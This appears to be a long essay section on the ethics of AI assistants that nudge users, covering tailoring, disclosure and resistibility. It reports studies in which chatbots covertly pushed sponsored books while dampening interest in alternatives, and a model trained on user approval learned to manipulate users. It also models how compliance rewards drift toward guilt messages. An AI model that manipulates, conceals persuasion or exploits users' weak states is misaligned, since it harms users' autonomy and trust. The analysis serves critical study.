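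Persuasion in everyday use may be much weaker than in these experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. This reasoning applies slightly less to a proactive assistant, which can raise the subject itself.

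This evidence is mainly about political opinions and donations. Getting someone to take a walk they already want to take is a different and probably easier task.

### Matching a nudge to a person

A few researchers have tailored nudges. Peer and colleagues (2020) measured people's decision-making styles, such as whether they tend to decide by intuition or by careful thought, and used the results to choose which nudge each person got to encourage a stronger password. In two large online studies, they found that matched nudges could be up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one. That is the best case, but it is still much more promising than the results for political messages. However, they measured the styles with questionnaires, which gave them an advantage over an assistant that guesses from chats.

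In *Does personality matter* (2024), researchers in Leeds instead used software to infer 113 personality features, including Big Five traits and values, from the writing of medical students and health workers. They showed the participants five kinds of nudge towards online learning resources. One kind, for instance, appealed to the example of well-known healthcare organisations, and another asked for a personal commitment. The researchers found that some of the features helped to predict which nudges people responded to, and suggest that different nudges may suit different personalities.

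That is weaker support for tailoring than it sounds. The study measured people's willingness to read a resource, not whether they read it. The 113 features and five nudges make 565 possible pairings, and about 28 of them would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance unless the analysis corrected for it. Scaled Insights, which owns the profiling software, also employed some of the researchers. A convincing trial would randomly give some people the nudge that matches their profile and others the nudge that works best on average, then count what they read.

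It would also need a third group with deliberately wrong matches, because bad guesses can make prompts less effective than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals aimed at demographic groups in two studies. Appeals aimed at the reader's own group raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, while those aimed at the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both.

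Let *p* be the share of people an assistant matches correctly, *g* the gain from a correct match and *l* the loss from a wrong one, both compared with sending everyone the generic message. Then:

average gain from tailoring = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Suppose a correct match gains *g* and a wrong match loses 1.5*g*. If 65 percent of people are placed in the correct half, as for neuroticism after guided chats, tailoring still gains a little, an average of 0.125*g* per person. At the 58 percent implied by Zhu and colleagues' best result, it loses an average of 0.05*g*, and the company would do better to send everyone the same message. A system that learns from each user's responses can correct its mistakes, but only after real people have received the wrong messages.

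### The case against uniform nudges

The best argument for tailoring is that it can spare people nudges that are bad for them, even if it doesn't persuade people more. A nudge that works on average can still be bad for many of the people who get it. Imagine that an assistant tells 100 users how far most people their age walk. Seventy take one more walk a week. The other thirty, who have bad knees or hate comparisons, get discouraged and take one fewer. The average rises by 0.4 walks a week per person, so the company calls the message a success and keeps sending it to everyone. If it stopped sending the message to those thirty, they would be better off and nobody else would lose anything.

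On this view, treating everyone alike favours whoever is closest to the average. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a personalised language model to a bespoke suit. An off-the-rack suit may fit well, especially on people of average build, but others need one made for them. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, make a similar point about robots. Software designed for a broad population often assumes an "average" user and can fail people whose needs or abilities are different. John, the exerciser whose digital coach kept quoting a doctor at him, was an early example of this problem.

 

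Even so, an assistant can often find out what suits someone by asking, as John's coach could have done. Andriella and colleagues call it customisation when users set a system's behaviour themselves. When a user picks "give me a schedule" over "find me company", the assistant learns what suits them more accurately than it would by guessing from their chats. But asking takes effort, and Andriella and colleagues point out that it disadvantages people who lack the time or confidence to adjust settings. An assistant could reasonably start from a guess and check it with the user.

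### Fit and weakness in the same trait

Tailoring improves fit when the assistant uses a trait to work out what would help a person or which reasons matter to them, such as by offering a schedule to someone who likes to plan. It exploits a weakness when the assistant uses the trait to find where the person's judgement is easiest to distort. For example, a threat moves an anxious person because they give the danger more weight than it deserves.

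It would be convenient if some traits were safe to use and others were not. But almost any trait can serve both purposes, as these invented walking prompts illustrate:

| The user is | A prompt that fits | A prompt that exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | Three walks placed in free slots this week | A chart that marks each missed day in red |
| Anxious | A short, familiar route with places to turn back | A warning that people who sit this much die young |
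| Agreeable | An offer to invite a friend who also wants to walk | A claim that the friend will be hurt if they stay in |
| Curious | A route through streets they haven't seen | A surprise that the assistant will reveal only once they set out |

Asking whether a prompt depends on the weakness is also not enough. The familiar route depends on the user's anxiety as much as the warning does, since a calm person wouldn't need places to turn back. But the route reduces fear's influence on the decision, while the warning increases it. Likewise, an assistant that remembers the ChatGPT user's fear of failure could break a career decision into small steps, or suggest that everyone else is already ahead. The user presumably mentioned the fear to get help with the decision, and would have good reason to feel betrayed by that comparison.

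True warnings are harder to classify. Suppose a doctor has told two people that sitting all day is bad for their hearts. One shrugs it off, and the other lies awake reading about heart attacks. If the aim is for both to have an accurate idea of the risk, the assistant should remind the first, because the second already overestimates it. But the second may well be more likely to respond to a reminder by going for a walk. A system rewarded for getting users to walk would then learn to send the warning to the person who needs it less. A company could check its own data to see whether frightening messages go mostly to users who were already frightened.

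Sending the warnings only to people who can handle them isn't safe either if the assistant has to guess who they are. At 65 percent accuracy, about a third of the users it considers calm belong in the anxious half. A schedule sent to the wrong person is a small nuisance, but a frightening warning could keep them awake all night. The more a message could hurt the wrong person, the stronger the evidence an assistant should need before sending it.

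In some cases, the message alone can't show whether a prompt suits someone or exploits them. A planner who can't bear an unfinished list would ask for a schedule, and it works partly because an unticked box bothers her. On most days that discomfort helps her do what she meant to do, but when her knee hurts, it may make her go out anyway.

An assistant can tell the two apart by how she responds when she has a good reason to stay in. If the schedule gets her out more often on ordinary days and she still rests when her knee hurts, it fits her. If she also walks more on days when her knee hurts, the schedule is working partly because she can't leave a box empty. Kirk and colleagues warn that the benefits and risks of personalised models are often this closely connected, and that a model tailored to someone won't necessarily lead to outcomes they would endorse on reflection. The assistant would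 need weeks of responses to know which is happening, including some from days when walking was a bad idea. In the meantime, it could offer her the same schedule without the boxes.

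## Transparency when every user gets a different message

An assistant might add tick boxes to a user's walking schedule because she can't bear to leave one unticked. Even if she likes the schedule, she might want to know why the boxes are there, so that she could ask for a plain list instead. Defenders of nudging often respond to the charge of manipulation in this way, saying that nudges should be disclosed so that people who object can choose differently. They worked out what disclosure requires for cafeterias, road markings and tax letters, which look much the same to everyone.

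### Being willing to defend it in public

Thaler and Sunstein rely on the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It bans a government from choosing any policy it could not or would not defend in public to its citizens. Hansen and Jespersen quote the two reasons Thaler and Sunstein give for the principle. A government that breaks it risks embarrassment, or worse, if the policy comes to light, and also fails to respect its citizens because it treats them as tools. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the principle to companies as well.

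The principle requires only that people be willing to explain their nudges. Carolyn could move the fruit without telling anyone and still comply, as long as she would happily defend it if a parent asked. Hansen and Jespersen object that an outright paternalist could comply just as easily. Thaler and Sunstein sometimes want more. They think a government that changes the default for organ donation shouldn't be secretive about it, and they oppose subliminal advertising even when the advertiser announces it beforehand, because people can't see it and so can't monitor it.

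The principle is harder to apply to an AI assistant because, when software picks the messages, two very different descriptions can fit the same product. Its maker could defend "we send helpful reminders at convenient times", but not "we tell people who feel low that they are letting themselves down". Perhaps nobody at the company has read a message that fits the second description. To apply the principle honestly, the company would have to look at which messages its system sends to whom, and ask whether it would defend that pattern.

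### Recognising each nudge

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Type transparency means announcing that a kind of influence is in use, while token transparency means that people can recognise each instance of it. Bovens gives the example of a government that tries to reduce obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. The government could announce that it was using subliminal images, but viewers still couldn't tell when they were seeing one. Bovens writes that they would be signing a blank cheque and could only hope that nobody spliced in advertisements for the government before the next election.

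Bovens asks only that a watchful person be able to identify the intention behind each nudge and raise the alarm. He doesn't think every nudge needs a sign. He expects that a billboard beside the food line explaining the research behind the layout would weaken the nudge, because these techniques "work best in the dark". Experts with special equipment might catch subliminal images, but he doesn't consider that enough, because people who never wanted the government to nudge them, and lost the vote, should be able to check for themselves.

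Hansen and Jespersen set a stricter standard, under which a nudge is transparent if the person it affects can reasonably be expected to work out both what it is for and how it works. They also distinguish nudges that engage reflective thinking from those that change automatic behaviour, which gives a grid with four cells. The examples below are theirs, except for Luke's text and Edna's pension default, which resemble others in the same cells.

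| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflective thinking | "Look right" painted on London streets; disturbing pictures on cigarette packets; Luke's text from his doctor | A doctor's clever framing of the risks of two treatments; an ice-cream freezer with its lid off |
| Changes automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane; a printer set to print on both sides | Smaller plates in a cafeteria; a layout that leads people to the salad first; Edna's pension default |

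Hansen and Jespersen regard the nudges in the right-hand column as manipulative and those in the left-hand column as not, at least in the underhanded sense that worries critics. They also think Bovens exaggerates the conflict between a nudge's openness and its effectiveness, since the painted words in London work because people notice them.

The cafeteria passes Bovens's transparency test because a watchful customer can see how someone has arranged the food. Hansen and Jespersen still place it in the non-transparent column of their grid because the ordinary customer probably won't think about the arrangement.

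By Hansen and Jespersen's definition, the learned wording from the walking example belongs in the top right, next to the doctor's framing. It gives the user something to think about, and its aim is obvious, but the user can't tell from reading it that the assistant mentioned the run of days because this user responds to such messages. A standard reminder with exactly the same words would belong in the top left.

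### What one user cannot see

A customer in Carolyn's cafeteria can see every dish, including the ones at the back, remember where the fruit was last week, and ask a friend whether the counter looked the same to them. An assistant's user sees only the message they receive, not what the assistant sent to other people, which messages it rejected, or what it inferred about them before it chose. If two friends compared phones, they would find that their messages differ, but they wouldn't know why, because their goals, calendars and habits differ too.

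A determined user could find out some of this. Suppose someone suspects that their assistant sends guilt messages when they are low, and they record their mood and its messages for 20 evenings. If it sent guilt messages on eight of the ten low evenings and only two of the ten others, they would have good evidence, because a split that lopsided would come up by chance only about twice in a hundred tries. But *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) describes a reasonable addition to Bovens's test by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who thinks that spotting a nudge shouldn't take unreasonable effort. Keeping records for almost three weeks to check one suspicion is a lot to ask.

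The diary also works only if the assistant keeps doing the same thing. People often learn to see through a nudge by encountering it more than once. Ivanković and Engelen give the example of a fake pothole painted on a road to slow drivers down, which may not fool the same driver twice. But if an assistant learns from responses, a message that no longer fools anyone stops earning rewards, and the assistant switches to another, so the user keeps getting messages they haven't yet learned to see through.

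### Four things to disclose

An assistant's maker could tell a user four separate things about a prompt. For the learned wording, they might read as follows:

1. **That it is a prompt.** Your assistant is sending this unasked, to suggest something to you.
2. **Its purpose.** It is meant to get you to go for a walk.
3. **The data.** The assistant used your calendar and your record of past walks.
4. **The reason for the wording.** It mentions your run of days because you go out more often after messages that do.

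Users can usually tell that a message is a prompt, and they can often see its purpose, though nothing about the café route reveals that the café is paying. They can sometimes guess the data, for instance when a reminder arrives just as a free half-hour begins. They can hardly ever guess the reason for the wording. The tests require different parts of this list:

| Test | What it covers | How the user would find out |
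|---|---|---|
| Publicity principle | All four | Perhaps never, as long as the company would defend them in public |
| Type transparency | Whichever of the four the company announces | From a general statement about how the assistant works |
| Bovens's watchful person | The prompt, its purpose and the reason for the wording | By examining each message |
| Hansen and Jespersen's transparency | The purpose and the reason for the wording, plus the data if the effect depends on them | By reading the message as an ordinary user |

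Bovens wants people to be able to recognise each interference, although his discussion of identifying the intention behind a nudge could be read as asking only that people know its purpose. In a cafeteria, the interference is the position of the fruit, which anyone can see. With learned wording, which Bovens wasn't considering, it is the selection of particular words for a particular reader, so nobody can recognise it without knowing why those words were chosen.

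Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, proposes a shorter list. He thinks that, to guard against manipulation, people need to know at least that a nudge is meant to influence them, and towards what. That covers Luke's text completely, but for the learned wording it would tell the user only what they already knew.

Writing out the reason for a message's wording is useful even if no user ever sees that reason. "You go out more often after messages that mention your run of days" is harmless, and some users would find it interesting. No company would want a user to read "Criticism works on you when you are feeling low." If a company would be ashamed to give the true reason for a message, the publicity principle rules that message out.

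### Who has to be watchful

Ivanković and Engelen accept Bovens's watchful person but ask how watchful people have to be. If an ordinary person must be able to spot a nudge without special effort, only the most obvious nudges are allowed, and people lose the benefit of many others. If everyone must learn to spot the subtle ones, they would need an enormous amount of training, which might not work, since some research suggests that framing influences even careful thinkers. Constant vigilance would also defeat one purpose of a good nudge, which is to spare people from thinking hard about every choice. Relying on expert whistleblowers alone would make everyone else's control over their own lives depend on those experts.

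Their solution is to share the work. Everyone gets a basic education in how nudges operate. The government publishes a register of the nudges it uses and their aims, which citizens debate. Experts monitor particular fields, such as health care, and warn everyone else. People can then follow nudges whose aims they share without much thought, and look closely at the ones they might oppose.

A register of nudges suits governments, which tend to use a technique openly and for a long time. Ivanković and Engelen say there shouldn't be too many nudges in the register, and that they should take fairly stable forms so that people can recognise them. The maker of an assistant that writes something new every evening can't register each message, but it could register the kinds of appeal the assistant uses, such as streaks and comparisons with other people, and the kinds it never uses.

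Experts would have a harder time, because a researcher who opens an account to investigate an assistant will get messages fitted to the researcher. If the assistant treats gullible or lonely people differently, an alert, well-informed tester is unlikely to notice. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval treated its simulated users differently in this way. To catch such a pattern, a watchdog would need the company's records or messages donated by many users. Users who can read an assistant's notes about them, as Muse's users can, may learn why a message was worded as it was, but only in their own case.

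### Fitting the explanation to the person

If software can tailor a nudge, it can also tailor the notice that discloses it. Calboli's *Personalized transparency in digital nudging* considers two ways a government might do this. The government could show the notice only to people who decide by intuition, on the grounds that people who tend to think decisions through will deliberate anyway and the notice might only distract them. Or it could give everyone the notice, in words or pictures, depending on which they take in better. Calboli thinks the government shouldn't drop the notice for anyone if that makes them less likely to deliberate or to scrutinise the policy, but he welcomes tailoring the format.

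That seems right, and it matters more when software has to guess how people think. If the software judged thinking styles no better than it judges anxiety, it would take the notice away from many people who needed it.

Choosing between words and pictures can also go wrong if the system is rewarded for the wrong thing. Calboli points out that "effective" means different things for a nudge and a safeguard. A nudge is effective if people do what it suggests, while a notice is effective if it lets them think about whether to do it. Suppose a company lets its assistant pick the notice as well as the prompt, and rewards it only when the user goes for a walk. If a clear notice puts some people off, the assistant will learn to show each of them the notice they are most likely to ignore.

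The proper reward is hard to measure. As Calboli says, a choice alone doesn't show whether someone thought about it, because a customer who takes the French fries may have carefully decided on a treat. He suggests that neuroscience might help. An assistant's maker could more easily ask a sample of users what they understood from the notice.

### Whether a warning weakens a nudge

Bovens expected nudges to become less effective as people learned more about them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with advance directives, in which people state what medical treatment they would want at the end of life. According to Ivanković and Engelen, telling people about the default didn't significantly reduce its effect. Those choices were hypothetical, but in 2018 Hendrik Bruns and four co-authors used real money, with a default that nudged participants to give away €8 of a €10 fee.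 Telling participants about the default made no significant difference there either.

Michaelsen finds the same in most of the later studies he reviews, but not all. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent when the researchers disclosed the default. In another study, a message about other people's behaviour encouraged participants to pick a riskier lottery, but it worked less well when the researchers disclosed the nudge.

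*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. People followed disclosed nudges slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared in the studies that also included a group without any nudge, and after some of the corrections for missing studies. The results give no sign that disclosure weakens these nudges and only weak evidence that it strengthens them.

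The 117 results cover a narrow range of nudges, though. Defaults account for 103 of them, and only two results came from the field rather than a laboratory or an online study. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which could increase compliance by itself.

Many participants didn't take in what the researchers told them. Michaelsen reports several studies in which only about half of participants, or fewer, correctly answered simple multiple-choice comprehension questions. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed a pre-selected option when no notice mentioned it, and almost 60 percent did when one was shown. These studies show the effect of telling people about a nudge, which isn't the same as the effect of their knowing about it. Telling someone that a box is pre-ticked is also very different from telling them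 that an assistant built a message around their fear of failure.

Even when people understand that they are being nudged, if disclosure doesn't change how they respond, the reason is unclear. Ivanković and Engelen point out that people may be happy to do what the nudge encourages, or they may find it hard to resist despite knowing about it.

### An experiment with sponsored books

The most relevant test for AI assistants comes from two shopping experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed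 books as sponsored, but most participants didn't know this.

The sponsored books came first for the search group and one chat group. In the other three chat groups, the researchers told the model to persuade people to pick a sponsored book. One of these groups got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" labels beside those products. In another, they also told the model to hide what it was doing.

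| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

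Salvi and colleagues compared how often people picked sponsored books when using a search page or a chatbot. People choosing at random would have picked one about 20 percent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the rate, bringing it to nearly three times the search page's rate. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models.

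The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true drop could have been about 12 points, or zero. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. But even a 12-point drop would have left nearly half the participants choosing sponsored books, more than twice the rate with search.

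The transcripts help to explain why the labels did so little. The models praised the sponsored books and linked them to what people had said they liked, but described the other books with caveats or in a flat line that gave no reason to read them. Without labels, the descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did most to dampen interest in the others, but the researchers didn't vary this directly, so it may not be the cause.

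A label on a sponsored book can't show how the model treated the unlabeled books. In terms of the four disclosures, participants learned that the chatbot was promoting some books and which ones, but not how it chose its words.

The models were about a third less successful when they hid their effort to influence people, which goes against the idea that hidden influence works best. A company might still prefer the hidden version, because it sold far more sponsored books than the search page did, and only 14.6 percent of the people who got it reported any bias.

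It is less clear whether the participants were worse off. After choosing, they could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had produced genuine conviction. The evidence for this is modest, because most people in every group took the dollar. The sponsored books were also a random fifth of those matching people's requests, so many participants may have liked theirs as much as the one they would otherwise have picked, just as Mary would have been content with either health plan. A real shop would instead promote whatever earned it the most.

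The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the dollar again. In the three groups where the model had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about five points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The labelled group changed as much as the other two, even though the labels had disclosed the sponsorship from the start. Perhaps people hadn't taken in the labels, or perhaps they couldn't tell from the word "Sponsored" what they would have objected to.

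The study covered a single session with a free book, so it can't show whether people grow warier of an assistant over several months or how they would choose when spending their own money.

### When people know and it works anyway

Disclosure is worth having even if it doesn't change what most people do. The participants who gave up their books at the end could do so only because someone had told them the truth. A user who learns why an assistant words its messages as it does can complain, change a setting or warn a friend, even if the latest message has already worked.

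A company can't make a bad message acceptable by adding a notice. Ivanković and Engelen discuss an example from Christian Coons and Michael Weber, in which someone tells you they are about to inject you with a love potion. The announcement doesn't make the injection permissible and may make it worse, because you can feel your judgement slipping away. Ivanković and Engelen reply that they defend only nudges that people can resist once they know about them. On that view, a company that relies on disclosure has to find out whether disclosing a nudge helps people resist it.

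The company could give a random half of its users the full explanation, including the reason for the wording, and check that they understood it. It could then compare how often the two halves acted on the prompts, and later ask those who did whether they were glad. The company has little to worry about if people who understand why the assistant mentions their streak go out as often as before and are glad they did. But if people understand why the assistant makes them feel guilty, and go out as often as before but resent it, the company should stop sending that message, however clearly it explains it.

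Where disclosure doesn't help, the way assistants influence users has to change. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that earns money from them, letting outsiders audit the instructions companies give their models, and limiting the persuasive techniques shopping assistants may use.

A company could also let users compare suggestions. A notice that the café pays for visits is honest, but it leaves the user with one route and a reason to distrust it. If the assistant also showed the route it would have suggested without the payment, the user could choose between them, just as anyone at Carolyn's counter can see both the fruit and the cake.

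## Freedom to refuse when the system learns from refusals

A user who sees both the plain route and the café's route can still refuse both and stay at home, so every option remains open, as Thaler and Sunstein require. But an assistant that learns from responses also records the refusal, and tomorrow it may use it to pick a message the user is less likely to refuse.

### What a free choice requires

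Keeping every option open isn't enough to leave someone free. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that people must also be able to say no easily. Thaler and Sunstein wanted this too, but they admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai's definition is easy resistibility: an influence is easily resistible if the person could effortlessly oppose it, supposing they didn't want to do what it encourages. That requires three things:

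1. The person can become aware of the pressure on them.
2. They can hold back the urge it sets off.
3. Neither the influence nor the circumstances seriously undermine their ability to do these things with little effort.

Saghai considers the third condition the most important in practice. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and deference to authority can all undermine it. An influence fails the condition if it puts people in such a state or reaches people already in one. The guilt message on a low evening fails because the user is already in such a state.

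Saghai uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that, like a nudge, leaves every option open and relies on quick, shallow thinking, but that people can't easily resist. One example is a television drug advert in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist the advert, but it takes effort. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, a reply to critics, Saghai (2013) adds that prods aren't always wrong. How much an influence controls people matters morally, but more for some choices than others.

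For public policy, Saghai counts an influence as easy to resist if the average person in the group could easily resist it. That standard suits a cafeteria, where everyone passes the same counter, but not an assistant that picks each message for one user, because that user may be unable to resist a message that most people would easily resist.

The definition also has a gap, which Saghai acknowledges. It depends on what people could do if they didn't want to go along, so it doesn't apply to someone who has no view yet. Proactive assistants look for things the user hasn't thought of, so they often make suggestions to people in this position.

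### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

Saghai's first condition seems to make transparency essential, since people can hardly become aware of hidden pressure. De Marco and Douglas (2023) disagree in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. In their example, a chief executive has the unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria placed at eye level because he wants his staff to buy them. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for and takes something healthier. He doesn't know that anyone arranged the food to influence him, and perhaps he couldn't easily have found out, but he resists the nudge without difficulty.

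A critic might say that the snacks never tempted Jacob, so he had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet. The snacks tempt her, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves them behind. Like Jacob, she doesn't know about Giovanni's plan.

Another objection is that Jacob and Liliana resist the food but not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to act against it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this definition would make resistibility much less important. Suppose a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and a customer easily takes the cake she would have taken anyway. If she had no way of knowing about the arrangement, she couldn't have intended to act against it, so the nudge would count as hard to resist, even though it is difficult to see what would be wrong with it.

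They also point out that disclosure can make a nudge harder to refuse. An employee who learns that the employer chose the default pension plan on purpose may take it as a recommendation from people who know more about pensions.

De Marco and Douglas are right that people can refuse an influence they haven't noticed. A user who has decided never to buy anything from a notification can turn down a tailored offer without knowing why it mentions scarcity. But Jacob has years of habit to rely on, so his case doesn't show how someone with weaker commitments would respond. De Marco and Douglas also limit their argument to individual nudges aimed at individual people, and by "easy to resist" they mean easy to resist the first time.

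Giovanni's counter stays the same when Jacob walks past it, but suppose it could learn from his refusals. On Monday it offers him crisps, and he refuses. On Tuesday it offers a "protein" bar with as much sugar as a chocolate bar, and on Friday it offers the same bar just after a bad meeting. Jacob's habit protects him only from food he recognises as unhealthy, and learning from his refusals would lead the counter to offer food he doesn't recognise as unhealthy. He could still refuse each offer without knowing that they were connected. But if he knew, he could treat them as one request that he had already refused, and stop considering each snack on its merits.

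### Nudges that follow people

In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either, but taking the hump fast only causes a jolt, while ignoring a turn that Google Maps suggests brings a new suggestion based on the car's new position and the traffic.

Yeung accepts that such software relies on the same simple mechanism as any other nudge, but thinks that constant updating makes it far more powerful. The software adjusts what each person sees in response to their behaviour and to trends across all its users. It also sends data back to the company, which can reuse them for other purposes. Facebook can influence millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

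A hypernudge changes when a person refuses it, whereas a cafeteria counter stays the same after one customer takes the cake. This is a better reason than reach to treat hypernudges as different in kind from older influences, since a television advert also reaches millions.

In *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, rather than a type of nudge. Personalisation alone isn't enough to make one. Mills discusses a programme that texted American students about their applications for financial aid, with different messages for those who hadn't started, those who were halfway through and those who had finished. These texts were personalised, but they changed only at set intervals and only in response to the student's progress, so Mills doesn't count them as a hypernudge.

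Mills writes that, unlike ordinary nudges, "hypernudges follow." Someone who declines to become an organ donor when they pass their driving test has finished with that nudge, but a hypernudge continues until the person accepts or leaves the system. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance. There is also a burden of experimentation, because people have to put up with the system's trials while it learns what works on them.

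If a hypernudge is an unusually powerful nudge, as Yeung's description suggests, an auditor looking for manipulation can start from a single message and ask which data and software produced it. If it is a system, as Mills argues, every message in it may be an ordinary, acceptable nudge, and the auditor has to look at the sequence, especially what the person receives after saying no. An auditor needs to do both, because the guilt message is objectionable even if the assistant sends it only once, while ten polite requests for the same thing may look harmless until someone reads them in order.

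Google Maps is a slightly misleading example of the problem, though, because it reroutes drivers towards a destination they chose. A driver who misses a turn refuses only one route, and most drivers are glad to be given another. They would feel differently if they had decided not to visit a café and the software kept finding new routes that passed it.

### Ten prompts and one yes

Suppose an assistant suggests that a user connect their email account. The user would rather not, but each time there is a 20 percent chance that they agree anyway, because they are tired or just want the message to go away. Judged one at a time, these prompts look fairly easy to resist, since the user turns down four out of five. If the chance of success is *p* each time and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one yes in *n* prompts is:

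chance of at least one yes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The company needs only one yes, so the user has to refuse every prompt. If the user has a 20 percent chance of accepting each prompt, independent of the others, the chance of at least one yes in ten prompts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. It passes 50 percent at the fourth prompt.

This matters most for requests where a single yes has a lasting effect, such as connecting an account or starting a subscription. By contrast, ten prompts to go for a walk, each with the same chance of success, would produce two walks on average, and agreeing to one wouldn't commit the user to another.

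Real responses aren't independent, and the result depends heavily on how they are related:

| Assumption | At least one yes in ten prompts |
|---|---|
| The chance is 20% every time | 89% |
| Fatigue: the chance starts at 20% and falls by a quarter after each prompt | 55% |
| Adaptation: the chance starts at 20% and rises by 2 points with each prompt | 97% |
| Half of users have a 40% chance each time, and the other half never agree | 50% |

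Fatigue helps the user a great deal, at least if the assistant keeps sending the same message at the same rate. But a message that has lost its effect may regain it after a rest. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards*, study bandit problems in which an option's expected reward drops when the system uses it, then recovers while it goes unused. If the assistant waited before each attempt until the chance of acceptance returned to 20 percent, it would again have an 89 percent chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts.

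In the last row, the average chance that a user agrees to the first prompt is still 20 percent, so a company that measured only first responses couldn't tell this case from the one in the first row. A user who has refused five times in a row has about a 93 percent chance of belonging to the half who never agree. Sending more prompts will mostly annoy people who have made up their minds, but it costs the company almost nothing.

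A high success rate doesn't by itself show that people have lost control. De Marco and Douglas doubt that a nudge's effectiveness is a simple measure of how hard it is to resist. If the user in this example had wanted to connect the account but kept forgetting, they would have welcomed an 89 percent chance of getting it done.

### How a system selects what people can't refuse

A system rewarded for compliance records a yes without knowing whether the person wanted to say it. Let *w* be the chance that a message finds or makes the person willing, and let *g* be the chance that they give in when they are unwilling. Then:

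chance of a yes = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *g*

A message can do better by raising either number. It raises *w* if it gives the person a good reason or arrives when they have time, and it raises *g* if it makes refusing unpleasant. These invented figures are for three prompts to go for a walk:

| Message | Willing (*w*) | Gives in if unwilling (*g*) | Says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
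| Guilt message | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| A friend is free to walk at six | 50% | 5% | 52.5% |

Suppose the friend is away, so that only the first two messages are available. The system then becomes harder to refuse in four steps:

1. The reward is the same for a willing yes and a reluctant one.
2. The two messages make the user equally willing, so the guilt message gets more yeses only because the user is worse at declining it.
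3. Each refusal lowers the system's estimate of the message the user refused. The plain reminder collects more refusals, so the system sends it less often.
4. The user therefore gets more and more guilt messages. At first an unwilling user could refuse 95 percent of the time, and by the end only about 70 percent.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The same process produced the guilt messages on low evenings in the earlier bandit example. Many of the states that Saghai lists, such as fatigue and stress, leave traces in a person's calendar and messages, so software can learn to use those states too.

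A system rewarded for compliance makes people less able to refuse only when it lacks better ways to make them willing. When the friend is available, the system selects the third message, which is the most helpful and as easy to refuse as the plain reminder. But it will often lack such an option, because a friend can't be free every evening, and no message can give someone a good reason to connect an account they have good reason to keep separate.

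A designer could leave the guilt message out, but a language model that writes its own messages may still produce one. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval. Their method could find manipulative answers only by sampling the model's ordinary, mostly harmless output and reinforcing whatever the users rated highly, but the model still learned to manipulate them.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps of a conversation, but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. So they haven't shown that a model learns to plan how to wear someone down over time. The four steps above don't require planning, though, because the system only has to keep count.

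### Habituation, muting and habit

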